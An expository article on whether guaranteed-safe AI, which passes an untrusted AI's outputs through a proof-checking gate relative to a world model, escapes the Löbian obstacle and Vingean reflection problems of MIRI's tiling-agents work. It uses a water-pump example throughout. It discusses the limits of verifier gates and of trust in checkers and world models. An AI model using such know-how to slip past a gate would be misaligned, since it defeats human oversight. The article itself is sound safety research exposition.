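# Does guaranteed-safe AI escape the problems of reflective stability and Vingean reflection?

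## What did Friendly AI try to prove, and what does guaranteed-safe AI prove instead?

Friendly AI and guaranteed-safe AI are two research programs that try to use mathematical proof to make powerful artificial intelligence safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist, introduced the term "Friendly AI" in the early 2000s for an artificial intelligence that would come to exceed human ability and still pursue goals that are good for people. The work was done mainly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California that Yudkowsky co-founded. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined guaranteed-safe AI and grouped several earlier proposals under the term. Friendly AI researchers wanted to build an agent that could prove things about its own future self. In guaranteed-safe AI, the agent is not trusted, and a separate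 program does the judging instead.

### An agent that rewrites itself

An AI that can do its designers' work can improve its own design, and the improved version can do the same again. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), MIRI's research agenda, traces this idea to the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop on AI and to I. J. Good, who observed in 1965 that the process could be self-reinforcing. An agent's successor is whatever it builds or turns itself into. After a thousand rounds, people would be living with a successor that no human wrote, and its behaviour would depend on whether the original goals had stayed intact through every round.

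Small risks add up along such a chain. If each rewrite independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting the goals, the chance that they are still intact after a thousand rewrites is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, about 37%. More testing gives only limited protection, because a search process can find solutions that its testers never imagined. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a genetic algorithm that was supposed to make an oscillator. It instead turned the tracks of its circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers.

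This is why a proof at every step is appealing. The current version of the AI hands over control only after proving that its replacement will pursue the same goals. A valid proof from true premises leaves no chance of error, not even one in a thousand, so the chain could in principle continue forever. An agent design has the tiling property if it approves successors of the same design without limit. An agent has a related property, reflective stability, if it would not want to change how it thinks or what it aims at, even if given the chance. None of this would show that the goals are good. Soares and Fallenstein treat the choice of goals as a separate challenge and look first for an architecture that will reliably pursue any goals at all.

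The plan ran into two problems. The first is that a successor worth building is smarter than its builder, so the builder cannot work out its exact actions in advance. Reasoning about such an agent is called Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The second is a problem in logic, and explaining it requires a few definitions.

### Theories, proofs and checkers

A formal theory is a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference. One example is Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, whose axioms include x + 0 = x and the principle of induction. From here on, T stands for a formal theory that is at least as strong as Peano arithmetic and whose proofs a program can check.

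A proof in T is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. If S means "the next number after", the core of a proof that 1 + 1 = 2 is S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0) = SS0. A proof checker is a program that decides whether a given text is a valid proof of a given statement. It would accept the full version of this derivation as a proof of 1 + 1 = 2 and reject it as a proof of 1 + 1 = 3. The checker just goes down the list, so it always finishes. Finding a proof is harder, and no program can tell for every statement whether one exists.

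Proofs are texts, and numbers can encode texts. So the claim that a proof of φ exists in T is itself a claim about numbers, which T can express. The notation for it is □φ; □(1 + 1 = 2), for instance, is true. Two further pieces of notation build on the box:

- Con(T) is the statement that T does not prove a contradiction, or in symbols ¬□(0 = 1).
- The soundness schema is the collection of all statements of the form □φ → φ, one for each sentence φ. One member is "if T proves that 7 is prime, then 7 is prime".

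Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, states that if T is consistent, then T does not prove Con(T). Peano arithmetic, for example, cannot prove that no derivation in Peano arithmetic ends in 0 = 1, although the stronger axioms of set theory can. It follows that a consistent T cannot prove every instance of the soundness schema, because T refutes 0 = 1, which makes the instance □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 equivalent to Con(T).

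If an agent approves its successors by proof, and a successor will act on whatever it proves in T, the natural way to approve it is to prove that whatever T proves is true (the soundness schema). An agent that itself reasons in T cannot prove the whole schema if T is consistent. Löb's theorem, which strengthens Gödel's, shows that T can prove an instance of the schema only for a sentence it already proves. This problem is known as the Löbian obstacle.

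### World model, specification, verifier

Guaranteed-safe AI starts from three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how an AI's outputs affect the world. The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier establishes, relative to the world model, that an output or a whole system meets the specification. Under Definition 3.1 of Dalrymple and colleagues, an AI system counts as guaranteed safe if these components supply it with a quantitative safety guarantee and meet three conditions:

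1. The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation.
2. The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. A finished proof will do, and so will a bound on a probability or a guarantee that holds in the limit of unlimited computation.
3. The world model covers every potential future effect of the AI and its environment that matters to the specification, and where feasible it errs on the side of including too much.

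Only the requirement on the verifier is mathematical. How much risk is acceptable is a political question. Whether the world model includes everything relevant is a question about the world, and no proof in T can establish that it does.

An appendix gives the definition in symbols. A policy π is the AI's rule for choosing actions based on its past observations and actions. A world model m takes a state and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the AI observes. It returns a set because the modeller may not know which distribution is right. A specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair (π, m), and the verifier V<sub>ψ</sub> computes or estimates that number. A guaranteed-safe system is a tuple ⟨π, m, ψ, V<sub>ψ</sub>⟩ for which V<sub>ψ</sub>(π, m) lies in a permissible set. The definition places no condition on how π is made,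 and Dalrymple and colleagues say explicitly that the AI at the core may come from any process and may remain uninterpretable.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by strength from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. The lower levels are forms of testing, such as standardised test suites and automated attempts to provoke a failure. Strong guarantees begin at level 8, where the verifier works through the possible cases and a formula gives the share not yet covered after any finite run. A level 9 verifier gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, meaning the true probability never exceeds it. Formal proof is the level 9 case in which the bound is zero relative to the world model. Level 10 also requires the proof to be short enough for people to read, understand and check.

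According to a footnote to the scale, level 9 rather than level 10 is enough for formal proofs, even when a machine smarter than its overseers writes them. This is because a proof is much harder to discover than to verify, and a few hundred lines of human-written code can do the verifying. People need to understand only that code, not the AI or the proof. Most of the case for guaranteed-safe AI as a way around the old problems depends on this footnote, and therefore on how far people can trust small checkers.

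### A pump setting at the gate

In these architectures the AI has no direct contact with the world, because a verifier must approve every output first. Older proposals for "boxing" an AI restricted its communication channels, whereas these architectures formally verify its outputs. Dalrymple and colleagues call this barrier a gate.

A town's water tank holds 100 cubic metres. The pump that fills it is either off or delivers 8 cubic metres a minute. An AI proposes the controller setting that switches the pump on and off.

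- **World model.** Each minute the volume rises by 8 if the pump is on, and falls by the amount the town draws, which may be anything from 2 to 6. The model puts no probabilities on the draw. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest the same treatment for human behaviour that resists prediction: the model allows a whole class of behaviours, and the verifier must cover each of them.
- **Specification.** The volume, read once a minute, always stays between 10 and 90.
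- **Output.** The tank now stands at 50. The AI proposes "on below 50, off at 50 or above".

The setting comes with a certificate, which is a proof that a checker can examine. The proof shows that the volume always stays between 44 and 56. It starts at 50. From any volume between 44 and 50, with the pump on, it gains between 2 and 6 and ends between 46 and 56. From any volume between 50 and 56, with the pump off, it loses between 2 and 6 and ends between 44 and 54. By induction, the volume stays in this range forever, and the range lies well inside the permitted one. The proof checker checks each line and accepts the proof, and the gate passes the setting to the pump. The check does not depend on how the AI found the numbers 44 and 56.

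Suppose the AI had proposed to switch at 88 instead. Starting from 87 cubic metres, the volume would rise to 93 in a minute when only 2 were drawn. The safety claim is therefore false, so a sound theory contains no proof of it and the old setting stays in force. The gate would also reject a safe setting if nobody had found a proof for it, which reduces performance but errs on the side of safety.

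Now a water main bursts and the draw rises to 20. Under the approved setting, the volume falls from 50 to 30, then 18, then 6, and the tank is below its floor in three minutes. The certificate is still a valid proof, but only about a world model in which mains do not burst.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply to this kind of worry that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that using a world model at least means writing them down. They also show how to discount a guarantee for possible error. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property that holds in the model for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. With an ε of one in a million per minute, the pump's guarantee holds with probability at least 99.86% over a day and about 59% over a year. The arithmetic is the same as for the thousand rewrites. The proof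 removes the compounding risk of errors in the reasoning, but the risk of errors in the model still compounds.

### Who proves what, and who trusts whom

In the Friendly AI plan, the agent itself searches for the proof and uses it to approve or reject its successor. In guaranteed-safe AI, any person or program may search for the proof, including the untrusted AI, but a fixed program outside that AI decides whether the proof is valid. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a specialised AI for this search, which interacts only with a theorem prover and a growing library of formal facts and takes no actions in the world.

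The proofs also differ in subject. A proof that a successor keeps its goals is about an agent, so it must cover everything that agent will ever do, including building further successors. The pump certificate is about one switching rule and a tank. Definition 3.1 also allows a guarantee about the AI's whole policy, but the gate can work with claims about single outputs, which may be far easier to prove.

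Each version of a self-rewriting agent must trust the reasoning of the next, and people must trust the first version and the method it uses to approve the others. With a gate, people don't have to trust the AI, but they do have to trust the checker and the theory T behind it, the world model, the specification, and the machinery that keeps a rejected output from taking effect. That is still a lot to trust, but people can in principle inspect all of it before the AI runs.

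### The agenda in 2026

Proving has advanced quickly since 2024, but the prospects for putting gates around powerful AI have worsened. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backs the agenda with £59 million through Safeguarded AI, a programme that David Dalrymple launched. It aimed to demonstrate a gate in safety-critical industries and so build agreement that powerful AI should run only behind one. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the programme had stopped funding specialised machine learning because frontier models would soon have most of the necessary skills. Nora Ammann, now the programme's director, moves the £18 million set aside for that work into tools in the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), and judges timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely than before. She is building an open-source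 toolkit with which fleets of AI agents can produce verified software and models. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, eight cybersecurity projects share another £22 million, and the programme ends in late 2027. Proofs have also become much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, work that used to take experts years. As proofs multiply, Ammann expects trust to depend mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people still have to audit.

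The pump's checker never had to prove its own logic sound, and nobody had to predict what the AI would think of next. But the example covered only one output, with every other part of the system fixed. Engineers will want a faster checker, the world model will grow as the town does, and sooner or later the output to be checked will be a new AI. Does the outside verifier escape the problems of reflective stability and Vingean reflection, or does it only postpone them until one of its own parts has to change?

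## Why can an agent not prove that a successor with the same logic is sound?

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (October 2013). They reduced the problem to a parent agent, A1, deciding whether to build an offspring, A0. Self-modification is the special case in which A0 replaces A1. Both agents have the same goal, G, and reason in the same theory, T.

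### The parent's argument

Suppose that A1 runs the pump for the town's water tank, and that G is the statement that the volume always stays between 10 and 90 cubic metres. A0 would do the job better, because it finds good settings faster. Both agents follow one rule: perform an act b only after finding a proof in T of b → G, which reads "if the agent performs b, then G holds". For A0, an act is a choice of pump setting. The act that A1 is considering is to build A0 and hand over the pump, so A1 needs a proof that doing this leads to G. The natural argument has four steps:

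1. If A1 builds A0, then A0 will perform some act b.
2. A0 performs b only if a proof of b → G exists in T. So □(b → G) holds.
3. If T proves b → G, then b → G is true. In symbols, □(b → G) → (b → G).
4. A0 performs b, and b → G is true, so G holds.

A1 can prove steps 1 and 2 by reading A0's source code. Step 1 holds if, when its search finds nothing better, A0 uses a default setting that has a safety proof. Step 2 holds if no command reaches the pump until a proof checker has accepted a proof. Step 3 is an instance of the soundness schema. A1 needs such an instance for every act A0 might perform, because it cannot predict which one A0 will choose.

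The engineers who built A1 presumably accept step 3, because they would have picked another theory if they didn't believe that whatever T proves is true. But A1 has to prove step 3 inside T, and T proves very few statements of that kind.

### Löb's theorem

The logician Martin Löb published his theorem in 1955, in answer to Leon Henkin's question about sentences that assert their own provability. It states that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. The converse is trivial, since a theorem follows from anything.

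The proof needs four facts about T, which Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, lists as the conditions for the theorem:

- **Self-reference.** For any φ there is a sentence L for which T proves L ↔ (□L → φ). Roughly, L means "if this sentence is provable, then φ". Sentences have code numbers, and a sentence can describe a calculation whose result is its own code number.
- **Necessitation.** If T proves x, then T also proves □x. Checking a given proof is a finite calculation, and T can reproduce any finite calculation.
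- **Distribution.** T proves □(x → y) → (□x → □y). Given a proof of x → y and a proof of x, one writes them one after the other and adds y as the last line.
- **Necessitation inside T.** T proves □x → □□x. This is the necessitation rule again, now as a theorem of T.

Now assume that T proves □φ → φ for some sentence φ. Then T proves each of these lines:

1. L ↔ (□L → φ). This holds by the choice of L.
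2. □(L → (□L → φ)). The left-to-right half of line 1 is a theorem, so by necessitation T proves that it is provable.
3. □L → □(□L → φ). Distribution moves the box onto each side of the main arrow. If L is provable, so is the conditional that follows from it.
4. □L → (□□L → □φ). Distribution does the same for the inner arrow.
5. □L → □□L. This is necessitation inside T.
6. □L → □φ. Given □L, line 5 supplies the □□L that line 4 requires, and □φ follows.
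7. □φ → φ. This is the assumption, and the proof uses it only here.
8. □L → φ. Lines 6 and 7 join up.
9. L. Line 8 is the right-hand side of line 1, so the left-hand side follows.
10. □L. Line 9 is a theorem, so by necessitation T proves that it is provable.
11. φ. This follows from lines 8 and 10.

The argument holds for any sentence φ. If φ is 0 = 1, the assumption on line 7 amounts to Con(T), and the result is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

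Ahrenbach points out that the usual logics of knowledge and belief, which game theorists and computer scientists use to model ideal reasoners, meet the same conditions once their agents can entertain self-referential sentences. In the standard logic of knowledge, the axiom "whatever an agent knows is true" takes the place of line 7, so the agent knows every sentence. A logician who designs a logic of belief can relax an axiom, and Ahrenbach offers two systems that do. The designer of A1 cannot do the same, because the four conditions are facts about proofs in T and hold for every T at least as strong as Peano arithmetic.

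### What this does to the parent

Let b be the act "switch the pump off for good". If A1 could prove step 3 for this b, then by Löb's theorem T would prove b → G, and a proof of b → G permits A0 to perform b. The same is true of every other act, so A1 can prove step 3 only for acts that it could have approved without A0's help. If A1 could prove step 3 for all acts, A0 would be free to do anything. A1 therefore cannot justify building A0, even though A0 follows the same rule and uses the same theory. A1 could check a finished proof from A0 line by line, but approving A0 means approving proofs that nobody has found yet.

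If we loosen the rule so that an act is acceptable when it leads to G or when T proves it acceptable, then T proves every act acceptable, including switching off the pump. The looser rule seems to let A1 rely on A0's proofs, since any act that T proves acceptable is now acceptable by definition. But this definition also means that T proves, for every act b, that if "b is acceptable" is provable, then b is acceptable. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves that every act b is acceptable.

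Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, found the same obstacle in an agent that already contains something like a gate. The agent has a fallback policy, such as doing nothing, and an intelligent component, the suggester, that the designers do not fully trust. The suggester proposes an action together with a proof in T that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. If a checker finds the proof valid, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it follows the fallback policy. People who believe that T is sound can see that the agent's expected utility is never lower than that of its fallback policy.

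Now the suggester proposes to rewrite the agent into a new one of the same design, perhaps with a better suggester. The agent has to prove that the rewrite is at least as good as the fallback. It can often prove that the new fallback policy is no worse than the old one. To go further, it must repeat inside T the argument that convinced the people. That argument assumes that T is sound, which T cannot prove, so there is no valid proof for the checker to accept. Fallenstein and Soares add that the obstacle also applies to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. A Gödel machine has a further difficulty because its fallback is to carry on as a Gödel machine, and it cannot rule out that its own theory is inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so carrying on might, by luck, lead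 it to adopt the best possible policy. It therefore cannot prove that any alternative is strictly better.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe a puzzle about agents that act only on proofs. No existing AI works this way, and they do not claim that the difficulty will block AI. Fallenstein and Soares concede that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they think it is a sensible place to start, since source code is a mathematical object and an AI that needs very high confidence in a property of its successor's code will probably use proof.

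### The danger of too much trust

Giving A1 the missing axiom would not solve the problem. We can write down a theory that includes the soundness schema for itself, but by Löb's theorem that theory is inconsistent. The trouble is easier to see in an example that Fallenstein and Soares take from Yudkowsky and call the procrastination paradox.

An agent wants a certain button pressed and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or wait and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons, "If I don't press now, then at the next step I'll either press the button or have found a good argument that it will still get pressed eventually. Either way it gets pressed, so I don't need to press it now." The agent reaches the same conclusion at every step and never presses the button. This can happen however the agent represents proofs, as long as it places enough trust in its later self's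 reasoning.

An agent that reasons in ordinary set theory cannot complete this argument, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore see the obstacle as also protecting the agent, and any way around it must avoid reintroducing the paradox.

*Naturalistic trust among AIs* gives a version of this problem that extends into the past. A mathematician proves a theorem by citing her thesis advisor's proof, which cites the advisor's own advisor, and so on forever. Infinitely many people have proved the theorem, but nobody has given a reason to believe it. Peano arithmetic rules this out because a mathematician can rely on her advisor's proof only if the advisor used a weaker system. The advisor's advisor must have used a still weaker one, and such a sequence must end at someone who proved the theorem without citing an advisor.

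### A chain that runs out

A1 can build A0 if A0 uses a weaker theory. Let T+1 be T plus the soundness schema for T, including the versions that cover all numbers at once, such as "for every n, if T proves φ(n), then φ(n)". One theory trusts another if it proves the other's soundness schema, so T+1 trusts T. Adding the schema for T+1 gives T+2, which trusts T+1, and so on. If the parent reasons in T+1 and the offspring in T, step 3 becomes □<sub>T</sub>(b → G) → (b → G), which is an axiom of the parent's theory, so the parent can complete the argument.

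But the offspring reasons in T, so it cannot use the same argument to justify building anything. Fallenstein and Soares give the example of an agent that starts seven levels above standard set theory and can rewrite itself seven times. An agent would have to start at T+1000 to rewrite itself a thousand times.

The descendants also lose mathematical ability. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster, which grows new ones according to a fixed rule. Every strategy eventually kills every hydra. Peano arithmetic proves this for hydras of any particular height, but it does not prove it for all heights. Adding the soundness schema for Peano arithmetic makes the general statement provable, because Peano arithmetic does prove that a proof exists for each height. An agent at the end of a chain of self-improvement can thus fail at problems that its ancestors could solve.

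Infinite numbers do not let the rewrites continue forever. Let T+ω be the theory that combines T+1, T+2, T+3 and so on. An agent that uses T+ω can trust every T+n, so it has no fixed limit on the number of rewrites. But it has to pick a particular T+n for its first offspring. If it picks T+1,000,000, the offspring and its descendants have a million rewrites left. The agent could start higher, at T+ω+1 or far beyond. But the numbers that label these theories are called ordinals, and every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite, so the chain ends after finitely many rewrites however high the parent starts.

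### A chain that never runs out

Suppose instead that the numbering runs upwards, so that T<sub>0</sub> trusts T<sub>1</sub>, T<sub>1</sub> trusts T<sub>2</sub>, and so on forever. Then there is no last agent. Each theory consists of T plus the soundness schema for the next theory, so the definition seems circular. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* gives a proof by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein that exactly one sequence of theories fits definitions of this kind.

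The theories in this simple sequence are inconsistent. Raising every index in a T<sub>0</sub> proof by one gives a proof in T<sub>1</sub>, and T<sub>0</sub> can prove that this always works. So T<sub>0</sub> proves that if 0 = 1 has a proof in T<sub>0</sub>, then it has one in T<sub>1</sub>. Since T<sub>0</sub> assumes that T<sub>1</sub> is sound, it also proves that 0 = 1 has no proof in T<sub>1</sub>, and therefore none in T<sub>0</sub>. T<sub>0</sub> thus proves its own consistency, which only an inconsistent theory can do.

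Yudkowsky and Herreshoff blocked this argument by putting a condition on the trust. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, or ZF, is the standard foundation for mathematics and much stronger than Peano arithmetic. Let ψ(n) be the statement that the number n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in ZF. The new axioms of T<sub>n</sub> are then

ψ(n) → (□<sub>n+1</sub>φ → φ),

where □<sub>n+1</sub> stands for provability in T<sub>n+1</sub>. Let T be Peano arithmetic. For any particular n, T can decode the number, check that it is not such a proof and so prove ψ(n). Each theory in the sequence therefore still trusts the next. To raise the indices in every possible proof, though, one would need ψ(n) for all n at once. That statement is Con(ZF), which Peano arithmetic cannot prove.

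The new theories are consistent as long as ZF is. Suppose that T<sub>0</sub> did contain a proof of 0 = 1. The first false statement in the proof must be one of the new axioms, because T<sub>0</sub>'s other axioms are true. For that axiom to be false, ψ(0) must be true and T<sub>1</sub> must prove something false. The same reasoning applies to T<sub>1</sub>, then to T<sub>2</sub> and so on, so ψ(n) is true for every n. So if T<sub>0</sub> is inconsistent, ZF is consistent. A theory weaker than ZF can carry out this argument. If T<sub>0</sub> really were inconsistent, the weaker theory could check the contradiction and prove Con(ZF). ZF would then prove Con(ZF) too, and by Gödel's theorem ZF would be inconsistent.

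The drawback is a false belief. Within T<sub>0</sub>, assuming that ψ(n) holds for every n makes the earlier argument work again, which leads to 0 = 1. So T<sub>0</sub> proves that ψ(n) fails for some n, which means that ZF is inconsistent. Every later theory in the sequence proves this too. An agent that uses one of these theories can check a billion numbers, find no contradiction in ZF among them and still be certain that one exists. This could affect what it does. Suppose someone proposes to leave the pump off until a computer search has found the contradiction. The agent can prove that the search will end, so if its goal were "the pump runs at some point", it would approve the plan, and the pump would never run.

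*Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) traces the same device to a 1988 paper by the logician Albert Visser, who was not writing about AI. It also cites a theorem by Fedor Pakhomov and Walsh which implies that no cleverer condition can avoid the false belief for agents that run on computers. A theory is 2-consistent if it proves no false statement of the form "for every x there is a y such that, for every z, P(x, y, z)", where a program can check P. Pakhomov and Walsh proved that no program can list an endless sequence of 2-consistent theories, each of which proves that the next is 2-consistent. A theory that fully trusts the next one proves that it is 2-consistent. If one theory in a chain of full trust were 2-consistent, what it proves about the next would be true, so every later theory would be 2-consistent too. The theorem rules this out for any endless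 chain of full trust that a program can list, so every theory in such a chain proves something false. Łełyk and Walsh do construct chains of 2-consistent theories, but no program can list the theories in them, so an agent that has to name its successor's theory cannot use them.

An agent does not need full trust in its successor's logic if its goal is simple enough. Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* replaces the soundness schema with a single statement, so that T<sub>n</sub> is Peano arithmetic plus ψ(n) → Con(T<sub>n+1</sub>). If ZF is consistent, everything these theories prove is true. The goal must have the form "for every t, P(t)", where a program can check P(t) for each t. The pump's goal qualifies because a program can work out the range of possible volumes for any minute.

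Consistency is enough for such goals because a false claim about them has a counterexample. Suppose T<sub>n+1</sub> proves that a setting keeps the tank within its limits, but in the world model the setting can fail at minute 300. What may happen at minute 300 is computable, so T<sub>n+1</sub> also proves that the setting can fail, which makes T<sub>n+1</sub> inconsistent. But T<sub>n</sub> proves that T<sub>n+1</sub> is consistent, so the parent can rely on the offspring's proofs about this goal. Every later generation can rely on its own offspring's proofs in the same way, and every theory is at least as strong as Peano arithmetic. Fallenstein's example of such a goal is "do not destroy the world".

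Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to agents that maximise a sum of future rewards, provided the rewards are computable and count for less the later they come. According to Łełyk and Walsh, there are also endless chains in which each theory proves the next reliable about statements of the form "for every t there is an s such that P(t, s)", such as "after every minute there is a later one at which the tank is full". For statements with one more "for every", the theorem by Pakhomov and Walsh rules out such a chain unless some of its theorems are false.

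### Safety for an unknown number of steps

The other way round the obstacle in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper keeps the same theory for parent and offspring. They call it parametric polymorphism. They add to T a symbol κ, which stands for a whole number whose value the theory leaves open. The extended theory, T<sub>κ</sub>, has the axioms

κ > 0 → (□φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1)),

where □ means provability in T<sub>κ</sub> itself. If φ does not mention κ, this is ordinary soundness on the condition that κ is greater than 0. T<sub>κ</sub> cannot prove the condition, so Löb's theorem does no damage.

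If everything T proves is true, the theorems of T<sub>κ</sub> are true whatever number κ stands for. When κ is 0, the new axioms hold because their condition fails. Now suppose that all the theorems are true when κ is 7, and let κ be 8. If T<sub>κ</sub> proves φ(κ), then φ(7), which is φ(κ − 1), is true, so the axiom holds. The theorems are therefore true when κ is 8 and, by induction, for every value.

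In the pump example, A0 now acts only on a proof that a setting keeps the tank within its limits for κ minutes. A1 can conclude from the existence of such a proof only that the tank is safe for κ − 1 minutes. If A1 also checks that the tank stays safe during the minute it takes to build A0, it has established the κ minutes of safety that its own rule requires. A0 can later approve an offspring in the same way, so the chain of successors has no last generation.

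People outside the system know that the theorems are true for every value of κ, so they can conclude that the tank is safe for any length of time, but the agents cannot. A0 cannot determine from a proof of safety for κ minutes whether the tank will be safe in a thousand minutes, because T<sub>κ</sub> cannot disprove that κ is 12. The symbol κ also corresponds to nothing in the tank or the town, and it is hard to say what an agent would mean by wanting to be safe for κ minutes. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff presented both constructions as technical solutions rather than as designs for a realistic agent.

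### Assertible instead of true

In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the mathematician Nik Weaver changes what an agent needs before it may act. He adds to arithmetic a predicate, "is assertible", which applies to a sentence if there is a perfect justification for asserting it. One axiom is that if φ holds, then φ is assertible, but the converse is not an axiom. The logic is also weaker than usual because it does not assume that every sentence is either assertible or not.

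The resulting system proves that all of its own theorems are assertible. Its axioms are assertible, and each step of a proof leads from assertible sentences to an assertible sentence, so the last line of any proof is assertible. This does not conflict with Löb's theorem, because the system cannot infer φ from "φ is assertible". Weaver leaves that step to the designers, who adopt what he calls the box rule, under which an agent may do anything given "φ is assertible" that it may do given φ. If A0 reports that it has proved φ, A1 can infer that φ is assertible and act on it without seeing the proof. Weaver also shows that, as long as the underlying arithmetic is sound, the system never proves a false arithmetical sentence assertible. The agent still has not proved its own logic sound in the ordinary sense. Its designers have accepted that arithmetic is sound, as they would have had to do anyway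 when they chose its axioms.

The method works when A1 itself performs the act. Weaver found it much harder to let A0 act independently, because A1 must then vouch in advance for every judgement A0 might make. His solution needs an endless series of symbols κ<sub>1</sub>, κ<sub>2</sub>, κ<sub>3</sub> and so on, each one greater than the next. No ordinary whole numbers can behave like this, but the axioms are consistent because any finite number of them can be satisfied together. Weaver thinks some such oddity is probably unavoidable unless the problem changes. One simple change he suggests is to let A0 think but not act, so that it becomes an assistant that proves theorems for A1. The proof-searching AI that Dalrymple and colleagues sketch for guaranteed-safe AI has the same restriction.

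## What does it take to trust a successor one cannot predict?

A1 had to prove T sound because it could not tell which pump setting A0 would choose. If A1 had known the choice, it could have checked that one setting without proving T sound, but then it would hardly have needed A0. *Vingean Reflection*, a paper by Fallenstein and Soares that MIRI's *New report* presented in January 2015, gives the general rule that an agent that could predict its smarter successors' actions in detail would already be as smart as they are. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had named this the Vingean principle two years earlier.

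The principle allows an agent to predict some of its successor's actions, but not what the successor would do in every situation it might meet. As Soares and Fallenstein point out, this rules out backwards induction, the textbook method in which a player works out what later players will do and reasons back from there.

### Knowing the aim without the moves

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Its programmers could not have listed its moves in advance, or they could have beaten Kasparov themselves. Yudkowsky uses the case in *Vingean reflection*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment. The programmers knew how Deep Blue searched through possible continuations, and concluded from this that it was trying to win and reasoning effectively to that end. That belief was abstract, but it was well founded and enough to justify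 running the machine. Similarly, a chess player who decides to think for another minute can't know what she will think of, but she expects her thoughts to aim at winning.

Chess is a limited domain, though. Soares and Fallenstein contrast a military drone with an artificial general that runs a whole war. Existing verification techniques could ensure that the drone follows certain rules of engagement, but the general has far more freedom and can invent strategies that nobody has considered.

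In the theory of tiling agents, the Vingean principle lets the parent mention the successor's actions only inside a quantifier, such as "for every act b". If the pump had just three possible settings, A1 could prove b → G for each safe one and confirm that A0 would pick one of those, without mentioning soundness. But if a setting can be any program that turns gauge readings into switch commands, A1 would have to repeat A0's whole search to do this. To follow the Vingean principle, A1 has to reason about all the settings together, so it needs a general statement that, for every b, if a proof of b → G exists, then b → G is true. T does not supply that statement because of Löb's theorem, and this is the Löbian obstacle.

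Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, violates the principle. An agent gives each outcome a number, its utility, and picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average. The probabilities express uncertainty about facts, and the agent is assumed to know everything that follows from the facts it knows. Soares and Fallenstein describe a box that holds a complicated machine, which drops a ball into one of two chutes. A standard probabilistic reasoner may be unsure which machine is inside, but once it knows, it is supposed to know where the ball will come out, however complicated the machine. Likewise, an ideal A1 that has read A0's source code knows every setting A0 will ever choose, while a real A1 could read every line and still not know. MIRI used proofs because they were a better model of this situation, since an agent can prove a general fact about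 a program without running it.

### A leader who prefers someone else

An agent is reflectively stable if it does not want to change how it thinks or what it aims at. An agent can lack this stability even if it has no difficulty with proofs or predictions.

Suppose the human manager of the town's pump is retiring and can read each candidate's complete instructions. The manager's rule is to pick the option whose expected volume is closest to 50 cubic metres. Half the days are quiet, and the volume can end at 40 or 70, so the manager would pick 40. The other half are busy, and it can end at 20 or 30, so the manager would pick 30. A candidate with the same rule would average 35. Another candidate picks 70 on quiet days and 30 on busy ones, which averages exactly 50. The manager's rule therefore favours the second candidate, even though on quiet days it makes a choice the manager never would.

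*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* proves a general theorem that a consequentialist always chooses a successor that acts as it would, when one is available, if and only if the consequentialist maximises expected utility. A consequentialist here is any agent whose choice depends only on the list of options and the probabilities of their outcomes. The main step of the proof constructs two successions that offer the leader the same list of options, although stability requires a different choice in each. The manager could have avoided the trouble by minimising the expected distance from 50. That distance is 15 for the like-minded candidate and 20 for the other, so the manager would choose the like-minded one.

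A1 has the opposite problem. Left alone, it would keep its goal and logic forever, but it can't approve a successor that shares them. So an agent can be unstable for reasons unrelated to Löb's theorem, and an agent with no incentive to change itself can still face the Löbian obstacle.

### Looking ahead with an oracle

If stability favours expected utility maximisers, they need some way to reason about agents like themselves. Self-reference makes this awkward, because a program could obtain a forecast of its own output and then do the opposite.

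In research at MIRI, Jessica Taylor, Paul Christiano and Fallenstein handled such cases with a "reflective oracle". It answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?", even when the program consults the same oracle. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. For the contrary program, with p set to one half, the oracle answers yes half the time, so the program outputs 1 half the time and no contradiction arises.

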